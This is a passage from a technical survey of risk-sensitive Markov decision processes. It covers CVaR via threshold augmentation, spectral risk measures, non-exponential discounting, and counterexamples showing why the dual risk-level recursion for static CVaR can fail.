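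$$u(x,s) = \min_{a \in D(x)} \mathbb{E}\Big[\, (C-s)^+ - s^- + \beta\, u\Big(X', \frac{s-C}{\beta}\Big) \,\Big|\, x, a \Big].$$

The term $(C-s)^+ - s^-$ is the cost charged in the current step, which is the part of $C$ beyond the threshold $s$. It is zero if $C$ is at most $s$, $C-s$ if $C$ exceeds a positive threshold, and all of $C$ if the threshold is already negative. With a threshold of 10, a cost of 13 produces an immediate charge of 3, and every later cost counts in full.

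In the two-step example with $s = 2$, a first cost of 4 now incurs an immediate charge of 2, and the risky action then adds 1.6 on average. A first cost of 0 incurs no charge, and the safe action that follows adds none. The expected total is $0.5 \cdot 3.6 = 1.8$, the same as the expected excess computed from the terminal cost.

The new operator is a contraction with factor $\beta$ on all bounded functions, because the step's cost does not depend on the function being updated and so cancels from the difference. Its unique fixed point is $u$, and value iteration converges to $u$ from any bounded starting function. The optimal actions do not change, since $s^-$ shifts the value of every action in an augmented state equally. Because $u$ is constant for negative $s$ and 0 from $\bar C/(1-\beta)$ upwards, a table has to cover only the thresholds in between. The same idea works for other criteria,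 and a general reward formula discussed later includes this one as a special case.

The change helps with finite tables, function approximation and learning, but it makes no difference to exact value iteration. If the agent starts the new recursion from 0 and adds $s^-$ to each result, it gets the function $w_n$ of the 2011 recursion at each step $n$.

### Rounding thresholds to a grid

Suppose a table stores thresholds at a spacing of $\Delta$. The updated threshold $(s-C)/\beta$ usually falls between two stored values, so the agent has to round it. When costs are nonnegative, rounding down makes the future look worse and rounding up makes it look better, so the results of the two computations bracket the true value. Each rounding changes $u$ by at most $\Delta$, and the first one takes place a step from now, so the total error is at most

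$$\beta\Delta + \beta^2\Delta + \dots = \frac{\beta\Delta}{1-\beta}.$$

Muni and colleagues divide this by $1-\tau$ to bound the error in the CVaR. They also prove that the policy found by rounding down has a true CVaR no worse than the computed one, so the agent has an upper bound on its risk before it acts.

They tried the method on a grid of 20 cells that a robot must cross. A step costs 1, or 10 in a crater, and with probability 0.25 the robot moves in an unintended direction. The discount factor was 0.9, and the table had 5,000 thresholds between −110 and 110, spaced about 0.044 apart. For a tail of 5%, their bound on the error is then about 7.9, which is not very informative when the return lies between 0 and 100.

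The division by $1-\tau$ is avoidable. Rounding a threshold down at step $k$ is no worse for the agent than an extra cost of $\Delta$ at that step, or $\beta^k\Delta$ after discounting. Together, the roundings are therefore no worse than adding $\beta\Delta/(1-\beta)$ to every return, which raises the CVaR by the same amount at any level. Choosing the starting threshold from the same grid adds at most another $\Delta$, so the total error is at most $\Delta/(1-\beta)$, or 0.44 for the robot. About half of the robot's table was also unnecessary, because $u$ is constant at negative thresholds.

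Even with this better bound, long horizons require many thresholds, because both the range of thresholds and the required fineness grow with $1/(1-\beta)$. If no cost exceeds 10 and the agent accepts an error of 0.1, it needs about 10,000 thresholds for each original state at $\beta = 0.9$, and about a million at $\beta = 0.99$.

Muni and colleagues solved the robot's problem by value iteration and by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from observed steps without knowing the probabilities. The threshold follows a known formula, so after each step the agent can update its estimates for all 5,000 thresholds, as if it had started the run with each of them. Muni and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

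They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds and tested the policies on 10,000 runs per level. As risk aversion increased, the robot entered craters less often and the worst returns improved. For small tails, both algorithms' policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral one. The two algorithms agreed closely except for tails of 50% to 60%, where the robot switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer route and Q-learning's results varied more. In a separate test, the gap between the values obtained by rounding up and by rounding down closed as the grid became finer.

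The experiment confirms that the method works on a small problem with a full table. It compares the method only with the risk-neutral policy. Measuring how much the immediate feedback helps would require a comparison with an agent that learns from the terminal cost alone. The experiment also does not include neural networks, where the unrestricted operator should matter most.

### How many samples the agent needs

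An agent who doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate them from samples and solve the estimated problem. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, calculate how many samples are enough. Their problem has finitely many states and actions, a horizon of about $T$ steps and no discounting. The state and action determine the cost, which lies between 0 and 1. For every step, state and action, the agent can draw independent samples of the next state.

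Their criteria have the form $\min_\theta \mathbb{E} f_\theta(R)$, where $\theta$ ranges over a bounded set. For CVaR, $\theta$ is the threshold $s$ and $f_s(R) = s + (R-s)^+/(1-\tau)$. They require that $f_\theta(R)$ changes by at most $L$ times any change in $R$, and that its rate of change with $\theta$ is bounded. Like Muni and colleagues, they write the criterion as a sum over the steps, replacing each step's cost with the amount by which it raises $f_\theta$ of the running total.

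To find the lowest possible risk to within $\varepsilon$ with high probability, it is enough to draw a total number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,T^4 L^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the largest numbers of states and actions at any step. The same samples also yield a nearly optimal policy. Evaluating a given policy takes only $T^3$ instead of $T^4$, provided that its action probabilities vary smoothly with the accumulated cost.

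The rate does not depend on the number of thresholds. The extra number makes the computation larger, but the agent has nothing to learn about it because it can calculate the next value from the cost. The proof takes some care because an optimal policy switches actions abruptly at thresholds. Chávez and Li replace this policy with a randomised one that is almost as good and changes gradually.

For expected cost, $L = 1$ and the bound matches the best possible rate. For CVaR, $L = 1/(1-\tau)$, so the general bound at $\tau = 0.95$ is 400 times as large. The bound gives a sufficient number of samples, and a cautious agent may need fewer.

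Chávez and Li also treat continuous states and actions when the system is driven by random noise whose distribution does not depend on the state or the action, so each noise sample gives information about all states. If the costs and the dynamics are Lipschitz, the number of samples needed grows with $T^5$ but no longer with the number of states or actions.

Other static criteria can be much harder to estimate. CVaR puts a fixed cap on how far reweighting can raise any outcome's probability. Chávez and Li study a wider family in which a penalty function limits the reweighting. If the penalty grows faster than linearly with the weight, a finite number of samples suffices, though that number may grow faster with $T$ and $1/\varepsilon$ than it does for expected cost. Otherwise, the problem is statistically intractable, because the reweighting can shift a fixed amount of probability to an arbitrarily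 rare outcome, and no number of samples can rule out a rare outcome that the agent has never seen.

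## Utility functions and spectral risk measures, from 2014

Exponential utility, the target-level criterion and the expected excess over a threshold are all expectations of a fixed function of the return. In 2014, Bäuerle and Rieder solved the general problem of minimising $\mathbb{E}\,U(R)$ for a continuous, strictly increasing function $U$ in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Like Howard and Matheson, they state the criterion as a certainty equivalent, $U^{-1}(\mathbb{E}\,U(R))$, which has the same optimal policies. For costs, the agent is risk-seeking if $U$ is concave and risk-averse if $U$ is convex, because each further unit of cost then increases $U$ more when the total is already high.

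### The accumulated cost and the discount factor

Suppose that after $n$ steps the discounted costs so far add up to $y$, and let $z = \beta^n$. If $R'$ is the remaining return as seen from that step, the total is $y + zR'$, and the agent has to minimise $\mathbb{E}\,U(y + zR')$. In general the best continuation depends on both numbers. The augmented state is therefore $(x, y, z)$, which starts at $(x, 0, 1)$, and the Bellman equation is

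$$V_{n+1}(x,y,z) = \min_{a \in D(x)} \mathbb{E}\big[\, V_n(X',\, y + zC,\, \beta z) \,\big|\, x, a \,\big], \qquad V_0(x,y,z) = U(y).$$

As in the 2011 theory, the augmented problem is an ordinary MDP with only a terminal cost, so a longer memory gains nothing.

Some functions need less. With exponential utility, the accumulated cost is only a common factor $e^{\lambda y}$, so the agent can forget it and track $z$ alone. With the power utility $U(x) = x^k$, the total scales:

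$$(y + zR')^k = z^k \Big(\frac{y}{z} + R'\Big)^k,$$

so the ratio $y/z$ is enough. CVaR needs one number for the same reason, because its kinked function scales too: $(y + zR' - s)^+$ is $z$ times the excess of $R'$ over $(s-y)/z$.

| Criterion | Extra numbers with discounting | Extra numbers without |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | none | none |
| Exponential utility | $z$ | none |
| Power utility | $y/z$ | $y$ |
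| CVaR, for a starting threshold $s$ | $(s-y)/z$ | $s-y$ |
| General utility | $y$ and $z$ | $y$ |

In the two-step example, remembering the first cost can help under power utility but not under exponential utility. After a first cost of 0, the agent compares $2^k$ for the safe action with $0.2 \cdot 8^k$ for the risky one, and prefers the safe one if $k$ is above 1.16. After a cost of 4, it compares $6^k$ with $0.8 \cdot 4^k + 0.2 \cdot 12^k$, and prefers the risky one if $k$ is below about 1.49. Between these exponents, it chooses the policy that is also best for CVaR at level 0.5, but for a different reason. Under power utility, a gamble of fixed size matters less the more cost the agent has already accumulated. An agent that minimises the expected squared cost chooses the safe action until its accumulated cost exceeds 11.

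Bäuerle and Rieder show the same contrast for a gambler who maximises the utility of her final capital. If she wins each game with probability 0.8, she bets 60% of her capital every time under logarithmic utility and 88% under the utility $\sqrt{x}$. Under exponential utility with a risk parameter of 0.1, she bets about 6.93 however much capital she has, provided that she can borrow.

### Convex and concave utilities over an infinite horizon

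For a finite horizon, $U$ can be any continuous and strictly increasing function. Under compactness and continuity conditions much like Assumption (C), Bäuerle and Rieder prove that some optimal policy depends only on the time and the augmented state.

For an infinite horizon with $\beta < 1$, they assume that each cost lies between two positive constants, $\underline{c}$ and $\bar C$, and that $U$ is either convex or concave. The optimal value is then the only solution of the Bellman equation between

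$$U\Big(y + \frac{z\underline{c}}{1-\beta}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad U\Big(y + \frac{z\bar C}{1-\beta}\Big)$$

within a class of suitably continuous functions. Value iteration rises to it from the lower bound and falls to it from the upper one, and one rule on the augmented states is optimal at every step. The rule can still depend on time, because $z$ reveals how many steps have passed.

The update is not a contraction, so the proof bounds the error from ignoring all costs after step $n$. Together these costs add at most $z\beta^n \bar C/(1-\beta)$ to the return, so they change its utility by at most that amount times the largest slope of $U$. A convex function is steepest at the largest possible total, which is finite because costs are bounded. A concave function is steepest at the smallest total, where the slope could be infinite, as it is for $\sqrt{x}$ at 0, but the positive minimum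 cost rules this out. In both cases the error goes to 0 with $\beta^n$. The same estimate works for any $U$ with a bounded slope, including S-shaped functions that are convex in one range and concave in another, although the theorems don't mention them.

Policy iteration converges as well. The agent evaluates a rule on the augmented states, switches to the actions that are best under that evaluation, and repeats.

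Bäuerle and Rieder found that when costs are not discounted, risk aversion can stop affecting the long-run average. If the system returns to the same states often enough under every stationary policy, then for $U(x) = x^k$ with $k \ge 1$ the lowest average cost equals the risk-neutral one. Random variation averages out over many steps, and because $U$ scales, dividing the total cost by the number of steps divides the certainty equivalent by the same number. Among stationary policies, the effect of risk aversion also disappears with CVaR. For "always risky" in the repeated safe-or-risky choice, the static CVaR per step at level 0.5 falls from about 1.85 over 100 repetitions to about 1.63 over 10,000, close to the mean of 1.6. Exponential utility does not scale, and its long-run risk per step stays above the mean.

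### Optimised certainty equivalents

Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle's optimised certainty equivalent generalises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. For costs it is

$$S_\ell(X) = \min_{s \in \mathbb{R}} \big\{ s + \mathbb{E}\,\ell(X - s) \big\},$$

where $\ell$ is convex and nondecreasing, with $\ell(0) = 0$ and a slope that passes through 1 at 0. As before, $s$ acts as a reserve, and $\ell$ is now the penalty for the difference between the cost and the reserve.

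- With $\ell(t) = t^+/(1-\tau)$ the formula gives CVaR.
- With $\ell(t) = (e^{\lambda t} - 1)/\lambda$ the best reserve is the entropic risk, and so is the minimum.
- With $\ell(t) = t + \kappa t^2$ the result is the mean plus $\kappa$ times the variance. This $\ell$ falls for very negative $t$, so it has to be flattened there, and the formula is then exact only for costs that never lie too far below their mean.

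Swapping the two minimisations, as for CVaR, leaves an expected utility problem for each $s$. For bounded rewards and an infinite discounted horizon, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that there is a best $s$ and an optimal policy that depends on the state, the accumulated reward minus $s$, and $\beta^n$. They assume one of the two standard sets of conditions for expected reward.

They also say that the static and nested problems are equivalent without discounting. This is true for the entropic risk measure but not for CVaR, as the two-step example shows.

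### Spectral risk measures

CVaR gives no weight at all to outcomes outside the worst share and equal weight to those inside it. An agent may want something more gradual, or may care about the mean as well as the tail. Carlo Acerbi introduced a suitable class of measures in 2002. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles,

$$\rho_\phi(X) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\, \phi(u)\, du,$$

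where the spectrum $\phi$ is nonnegative, never decreases and integrates to 1, so a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. Equivalently, $\rho_\phi$ is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. All spectral risk measures are coherent.

Half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.5 is a spectral risk measure whose spectrum is 0.5 below $u = 0.5$ and 1.5 above. In the two-step example, the policy "safe after 0, risky after 4" has a value of $(3.8 + 5.6)/2 = 4.7$. "Always safe" and "always risky" both have a value of 5.0, and the remaining policy has a value of 5.1.

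When the mixture contains several CVaRs, each has its own threshold, and the agent needs the second number to track them. Suppose $\beta = 0.9$, the thresholds are 10 and 20, and the first cost is 4. The updated thresholds are 6.67 and 17.78, so the gap has grown from 10 to 11.11. Every gap grows by the factor $1/\beta$ at each step, so the pair $(y, z)$ is enough to recover all the thresholds, however many there are.

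Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, solve the decision problem for any bounded spectrum. They start from a formula that Alois Pichler proved in 2015:

$$\rho_\phi(X) = \min_{g} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\,g(X) + \int_0^1 g^*(\phi(u))\, du \Big\}, \qquad g^*(w) = \sup_x \{xw - g(x)\}.$$

The minimum runs over all increasing convex functions $g$. By the definition of $g^*$, $g(x) + g^*(w)$ is at least $xw$ for all $x$ and $w$. Substituting the quantile $\mathrm{VaR}_u(X)$ for $x$ and the weight $\phi(u)$ for $w$, then averaging over $u$, turns the left side into the bracket and the right side into $\rho_\phi(X)$, so the bracket is at least $\rho_\phi(X)$. The two are equal if the slope of $g$ at each quantile is the weight of that quantile. For CVaR, the best $g$ is $s + (x-s)^+/(1-\tau)$ with $s$ equal to the VaR, the integral is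 0, and the formula reduces to that of Rockafellar and Uryasev.

The agent can again minimise over policies first. For a fixed $g$, the inner problem is to minimise $\mathbb{E}\,g(R)$, which is an ordinary MDP on the states $(x, y, z)$. The outer problem is a search over functions instead of numbers, so it is less obvious that a best one exists. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that it does (Theorem 7.5). It is enough to consider functions whose slope is at most $\phi(1)$, the largest weight, and which lie between 0 and $\phi(1)x^+ + \bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the risk of some known policy. These functions form a compact set because they share a slope limit and bounds. The inner value and the integral are both lower semicontinuous in $g$, so their sum attains its minimum on that set. A policy that is optimal for the minimising $g$ also minimises the spectral risk among all history-dependent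 policies.

### Costs without an upper bound

Uğurlu had extended the CVaR problem from bounded costs to costs with finite means, but only with a threshold fixed in advance. Bäuerle and Glauner assume only a lower bound on the costs and, from every starting state, at least one policy with a finite expected total. A spectral risk is never below the mean, so any policy with an infinite mean also has infinite risk and the agent can discard it. CVaR is itself a spectral risk measure, so their theorem shows that a best threshold exists in this setting too and need not be fixed in advance.

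The other conditions are close to Assumption (C). In particular, the next state must be a continuous function of the current state and action, given the random noise. When states are real numbers and the model is monotone, semicontinuity is enough. Over an infinite horizon with unbounded costs, the Bellman equation may have more than one solution above $g(y)$. The optimal value is the smallest of these, so value iteration has to start from $g(y)$ and work upwards.

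Their application is an insurer that buys new reinsurance each period to limit its cost of capital. If the premium is a fixed multiple of the expected payout, it is optimal to buy stop-loss contracts, under which the reinsurer pays all losses above an agreed amount.

### Approximating the best function

To compute a solution, Bäuerle and Glauner do assume bounded costs, so that the return cannot exceed some $\hat c$. They replace $g$ with a function that is linear between $m$ evenly spaced points on $[0, \hat c]$ and prove that this changes the lowest risk by at most

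$$\frac{2\phi(1)\,\hat c}{m-1}.$$

The outer problem then has $m$ unknowns. It is not convex, so they suggest a global search method such as simulated annealing. Every trial function requires solving an augmented MDP.

This is a heavy computation. Suppose no cost exceeds 10 and $\beta = 0.9$, so $\hat c = 100$. For half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.5, an error of at most 0.1 requires 3,001 points. But this measure has only one threshold, so the agent could search over that threshold instead. In general, a mixture of a few CVaRs needs only one unknown for each level. The piecewise linear method is most useful when the spectrum rises continuously, but then there are many unknowns.

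### Learning spectral policies from return distributions

In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) avoid the global search. Their algorithm uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses experience to estimate the whole distribution of the remaining return for each state and action. Here the estimate is a list of equally likely values, and the states include $y$ and $z$.

The algorithm alternates between the two minimisations. For the current policy, the best $g$ follows from the formula, because its thresholds are the quantiles of that policy's return. The agent then learns a new policy with this $g$ fixed, and the two steps repeat. In the inner problem, the error after $k$ exact updates shrinks in proportion to $\beta^{k+1}$.

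No round can make the risk worse, but the procedure can stop before reaching the optimum. In the two-step example at level 0.55, an agent who starts with "always safe" keeps that policy, because its VaR of 6 is the local minimum at which an ordinary bisection also stops. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge this and prove only that the values improve monotonically and bound the optimum from one side. They think searching over all the thresholds of a general spectrum would take too much computation.

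The shortcut seems to have reduced performance only slightly in their tests. They compared the average profit over the worst half of runs on a simulated task of trading an asset whose price reverts to its mean. Their algorithm averaged 0.27, and a method that searches over the CVaR threshold averaged 0.28. A method that applied CVaR separately at each step averaged 0.14, and a risk-neutral method averaged −0.24.

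The harder test was landing a simulated spacecraft in wind. The table gives mean scores, where higher is better.

| Objective in training | Mean over all runs | Mean over the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score (standard algorithm) | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| CVaR of the worst 20% | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half expected score, half that CVaR | 31.7 | −2.9 |

Surprisingly, training on the mixed objective gave better results on the worst 20% than training on the worst 20% alone. Moghimi and Ku argue that a pure CVaR objective excludes the agent's successes, so the agent learns little from them. This is plausible, but the standard deviations across training runs range from 9 to 23 points, so the results are weak evidence that the mixed objective is better.

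### Risk measures implied at later times

Moghimi and Ku also ask what risk measure an agent with a static criterion is applying midway through a run. They use a theorem by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler that splits a coherent risk measure into conditional parts. At a later state, each CVaR in the mixture gets a new tail mass, which is the probability, given that state, that the run ends in that CVaR's original worst share of outcomes. The weights shift towards the CVaRs whose original worst share has become more likely.

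One of their examples gives weight 0.7 to the worst 40% of returns and 0.3 to the worst 80%. After one step, these percentages rise to 50% and 87% in the less favourable of two states and fall to 25% and 70% in the other. Recombining the conditional risks gives exactly the original value, 5.5875.

The result explains the optimal policy for plain CVaR in the two-step example. After a first cost of 4, the tail mass is 1, so the implied measure is the expectation, and the risky action has the lower expected cost.

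These measures do not always preserve the optimality of the policy, although Moghimi and Ku describe them as doing so. For example, when the risk measure is half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.5, the only optimal policy is "safe after 0, risky after 4". After a first cost of 0, no run ends in the worst half, so the CVaR part drops out and the implied measure is the expectation. The risky action then has the lower expected cost, 1.6 against 2 for the safe action. An agent who switched to it would be following "always risky", which has a risk of 5.0 instead of 4.7.

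The implied measures are computed for a fixed policy, so they don't account for how the tail would change if the agent switched policies. The plan does stay optimal when the objective is the expected value of $g(y + zR')$, with the $g$ chosen at the start.

### Discounting that is not exponential

The state already records the discount factor, so it need not be a power of $\beta$. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, allow any weights $d_t$ that start at 1 and never increase. Their main example is hyperbolic discounting, such as $d_t = 1/(1+t)$, which psychologists use to describe impatience. Someone with these weights prefers \$1 today to \$1.10 tomorrow, but prefers \$1.10 in 366 days to \$1 in 365 days.

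The threshold update becomes $s' = (s - C)\,d_t/d_{t+1}$, and the policy may depend on time. For a finite horizon, Moghimi and colleagues prove that backward induction finds an optimal policy for each starting threshold. The agent then searches for the best starting threshold. For convex functions of the cost, this result already follows from Bäuerle and Glauner, who let costs vary with time, so the costs can include any discount weights.

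A small grid problem shows how time and risk preferences interact. The agent commits to one of six targets, and target $i$ pays out at step $2i-1$. Targets 1 to 6 pay 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a certain 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30, with equal probabilities. Each combination of criterion and discounting leads to a different choice:

| Criterion | $d_t = 0.8^t$ | $d_t = 1/(1+t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | target 2 | target 1 |
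| Entropic, $\lambda = 0.5$ | target 3 | target 5 |
| Entropic, $\lambda = 1.5$ | target 4 | target 6 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents a more distant one. It penalises the first few steps of delay heavily and later steps only lightly, so a risk-averse agent that has ruled out the nearby gambles loses little by waiting longer for a safer payoff.

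Over an infinite horizon, the ratio $d_{t+1}/d_t$ tends to 1 under hyperbolic discounting, so the usual convergence argument fails. Moghimi and colleagues cap the ratio below 1 from some step $T$ onwards and let the agent follow a risk-neutral policy from then on. For the entropic risk measure, they prove that the loss from this switch is at most $\lambda \Delta^2 D_T^2/8$, where $\Delta$ is the range of a single reward and $D_T$ is the sum of all discount weights from step $T$. The bound also covers exponential discounting, where it is conservative. In the repeated safe-or-risky problem with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, it guarantees a loss below 0.01 only if the switch happens at step 43 or later, although the optimal policy is already risk-neutral from step 4.

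For larger problems, they approximate the hyperbolic weights by a sum of exponential ones and learn a return distribution for each. William Fedus and colleagues used a similar method in 2019, but with a stationary policy, which in effect restarts the discounting at every step. On 50 Atari video games, with three training runs per game, the time-dependent version scored higher than the stationary one in 39. The mean improvement was 39.9% and the median 18.1%. Training lasted 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. The experiment compares only how the two versions treat time, so it does not test the risk-averse criteria.

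## Recursion on the risk level and why it fails, 2015 to 2025

With a long horizon, Bäuerle and Ott's method may need a very large table of thresholds. A method proposed in 2015 was meant to avoid this by adding the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1, to the state. It also needs no outer search for a starting threshold. Many researchers adopted it over the next eight years, but for CVaR it can return a value that no policy attains and select the wrong policy.

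### The dual form of CVaR

The formulas are shorter in terms of the tail mass $\alpha = 1-\tau$, so let $C_\alpha(X)$ be the mean cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. $C_1$ is the expectation and $C_0$ the worst case. The method starts from the dual form of CVaR,

$$C_\alpha(X) = \max_\xi \big\{\, \mathbb{E}[\xi X] \;:\; 0 \le \xi \le 1/\alpha,\ \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1 \,\big\}.$$

This is the opponent from the comparison of static and nested CVaR, who multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor $\xi$ of at most $1/\alpha$. The opponent does best by giving the full factor $1/\alpha$ to the highest costs until their original probabilities add up to $\alpha$, and 0 to everything else. The new expectation is the mean cost over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes.

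The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula expresses the same number as a minimum over a threshold. Either formula works for a given random cost, but when the agent is also choosing a policy, it matters which one is used.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

Pflug and Pichler proved that the reweighting can be carried out one step at a time. If $p(x')$ is the probability that the next state is $x'$, then

$$C_\alpha(R) = \max_b \sum_{x'} p(x')\, b(x')\, C_{\alpha b(x')}\big(R \mid x'\big),$$

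where the factors $b(x')$ lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and satisfy $\sum_{x'} p(x')\, b(x') = 1$.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. Let $\xi$ be any reweighting of whole runs, and let $b(x')$ be its average over the runs that pass through $x'$. Within that branch, $\xi$ is $b(x')$ times a second factor that averages 1. Since $\xi$ is at most $1/\alpha$, the second factor is at most $1/(\alpha b(x'))$, which is the cap for a CVaR with tail mass $\alpha b(x')$. Once the opponent fixes $b$, the branches no longer constrain each other, so the opponent can solve each one separately.

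As in Moghimi and Ku's implied measures, the new tail mass $\alpha b(x')$ is the fraction of runs through $x'$ that belong to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all runs. In the two-step example, the worst half of runs under "always risky" contains 80% of the runs that began with a cost of 4 and 20% of those that began with 0. The CVaR of the total is 6 in the first branch at tail mass 0.8, and 8 in the second at tail mass 0.2. The opponent's weights on the branches are also 0.8 and 0.2, so the correct static CVaR is $0.8 \cdot 6 + 0.2 \cdot 8 = 6.4$. The nested criterion gives 7.2 because it keeps the tail mass at 0.5 in both branches.

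Repeating the split at every step gives a backward recursion for the static CVaR of a fixed policy. The recursion has to store values for many tail masses, because which ones it needs depends on the opponent's choice.

### From evaluation to optimisation

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, used the decomposition to search for the best policy. Their state is the pair $(x, \alpha)$, and for costs their recursion is

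$$V_{n+1}(x,\alpha) = \min_{a \in D(x)} \max_b \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x,a)\, b(x') \big[\, c(x,a,x') + \beta V_n\big(x', \alpha b(x')\big) \,\big],$$

where $c(x,a,x')$ is the cost of the step. They store the values at a limited number of tail masses and interpolate between them. The method seemed to have a further advantage, since one table would contain the optimal values and policies for every risk level.

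The difficulty is the order in which the agent and the opponent choose. To minimise the static CVaR, the agent has to solve

$$\min_\pi \max_b \sum_{x'} p(x')\, b(x')\, C^\pi_{\alpha b(x')}\big(R \mid x'\big).$$

It commits to a plan for every later state, and the opponent then picks the worst weights for that plan. In the recursion, $V_n(x', \alpha b(x'))$ is already minimised over later actions for each possible tail mass, so the recursion computes

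$$\max_b \sum_{x'} p(x')\, b(x') \min_\pi C^\pi_{\alpha b(x')}\big(R \mid x'\big).$$

Here the opponent chooses first and the agent replies. The agent never does worse by moving second, so the second value is at most the first. Chow and colleagues assumed that the two values are equal, which is true only if the game has a saddle point, meaning a plan and a set of weights that are each a best reply to the other.

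The two-step example does have one. Let $y$ be the tail mass after a first cost of 4, so that it is $1-y$ after a first cost of 0. The risky action has a lower CVaR than the safe one only at tail masses above 0.8. Multiplying each branch's CVaR by its weight, the recursion maximises

$$\min\{2(1-y),\, 1.6\} + 4y + \min\{2y,\, 1.6\}$$

over $y$. The maximum is 5.6 at $y = 1$. The agent then takes the risky action after 4, where the tail mass is 1, and the safe action after 0, where the tail mass is 0 and only the worst case counts. Both the value and the policy are correct.

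### A counterexample with two states

Hau and colleagues found a problem of about the same size in which the exchange fails. They use rewards, so the agent now maximises, CVaR is the mean of the lowest outcomes, and the opponent tries to lower it. The tail mass is 0.5.

The system starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 the only action gives a reward of 10. In state 1 the agent chooses between $a_1$, which gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and $a_2$, which gives 0.

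There are two deterministic policies. Under $a_2$, the worst half of the runs are those that start in state 1, so the CVaR is 0. Under $a_1$, the worst half consists of the runs that yield −50, which have overall probability 0.2, and enough of the runs that yield 10 to make up the remaining 0.3. The CVaR is then $(0.2 \cdot (-50) + 0.3 \cdot 10)/0.5 = -14$, so the best policy takes $a_2$.

The opponent can at most double the probability of each starting state, so it can put any weight from 0 to 1 on state 1. This weight happens to equal the tail mass in state 1. The table gives the reweighted value of each action at four weights.

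| Weight on state 1 | Value with $a_1$ | Value with $a_2$ | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The lowest value with $a_1$ is −14 and the lowest with $a_2$ is 0, so an agent who commits to an action first can secure 0. The recursion maximizes over actions at each weight and then minimizes over weights, which gives 4, a CVaR that no policy has. The worst case for an agent committed to $a_2$ is a weight of 1 on state 1, but in the recursion the agent switches to $a_1$ at that weight, which yields 40 on average.

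At a weight of 0.6 the two actions are tied. An agent who breaks the tie in favour of $a_1$ gets a CVaR of −14.

Randomising can close such a gap in many games, but it does not help here because the opponent can also change the probabilities of the agent's own coin toss.

### Why a finer grid does not help

A finer grid of risk levels reduces the interpolation error but not the difference between 4 and 0, because the values in the table above are exact and involve no grid. Before 2023, researchers generally accepted that the method would find the optimal policy if the grid was fine enough.

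In a second example from the same work, the recursion misses the best policy however it breaks ties. The system again starts in either state with equal probability, and state 2 pays 200. A poster by Hau and colleagues shows the three actions in state 1, whose CVaRs within that state are as follows.

| Action in state 1 | Tail mass 0.25 | Tail mass 0.5 | Tail mass 0.75 | Tail mass 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
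| $a_1$: −600 (0.25) or 600 (0.75) | −600 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| $a_2$: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$: −100 (0.5) or 400 (0.5) | −100 | −100 | 67 | 150 |

The recursion never selects $a_3$, because $a_2$ is better than $a_3$ for tail masses up to 0.5 and $a_1$ is better than $a_3$ from 0.5 upwards. Yet $a_3$ is the best action for an initial tail mass of 0.5. Seen from the start, its worst half consists of the −100 with probability 0.25 and part of the 200 with probability 0.25, so its CVaR is 50. The other two actions both have a CVaR of 0. The recursion gives a value of 100, but the policy it selects has a CVaR of 0, which is below the optimal 50.

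The 2011 method solves this example correctly. In terms of rewards, its threshold is a target, and the agent minimises the expected shortfall below it. With a target of 200, the expected shortfall in state 1 is 200 for $a_1$, 200 for $a_2$ and 150 for $a_3$, so the agent chooses $a_3$. State 2 has no shortfall. The criterion therefore equals $200 - 2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 150 = 50$.

The threshold method remains valid because, for costs, it swaps the order of two minimisations, which requires no saddle point. Hau and colleagues state that their result does not affect such methods.

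Hau and colleagues name six papers that claimed or conjectured optimality results their theorem refutes, and they note that other researchers had used the method to plan the motion of automated vehicles. Margaret Chapman and colleagues had hinted at the problem in 2019 and 2022. Hau and colleagues suspect that it otherwise went unnoticed because the recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy.

### The evaluation gap

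Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examine this failure in terms of policy evaluation. The recursion produces a risk-dependent policy, which chooses each action based on the state and the current tail mass. Once the initial tail mass is fixed, the policy is equivalent to an ordinary history-dependent plan. They define the CVaR evaluation gap as the value the recursion assigns to the policy minus the plan's true CVaR. This gap is never negative when outcomes are rewards.

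In the second example, the gap is 100. In state 1, the recursion's policy takes $a_2$ when the tail mass is at most 0.5 and $a_1$ when it is higher. The opponent leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so the tail mass in state 1 stays at 0.5, the agent takes $a_2$, and the value is the average of 0 and 200. But the worst half of runs under this plan are those that start in state 1. To measure their mean, the opponent has to double the weight on state 1, which raises the tail mass there to 1. The policy takes $a_1$ at that tail mass, so the recursion never evaluates the plan that the agent carries out.

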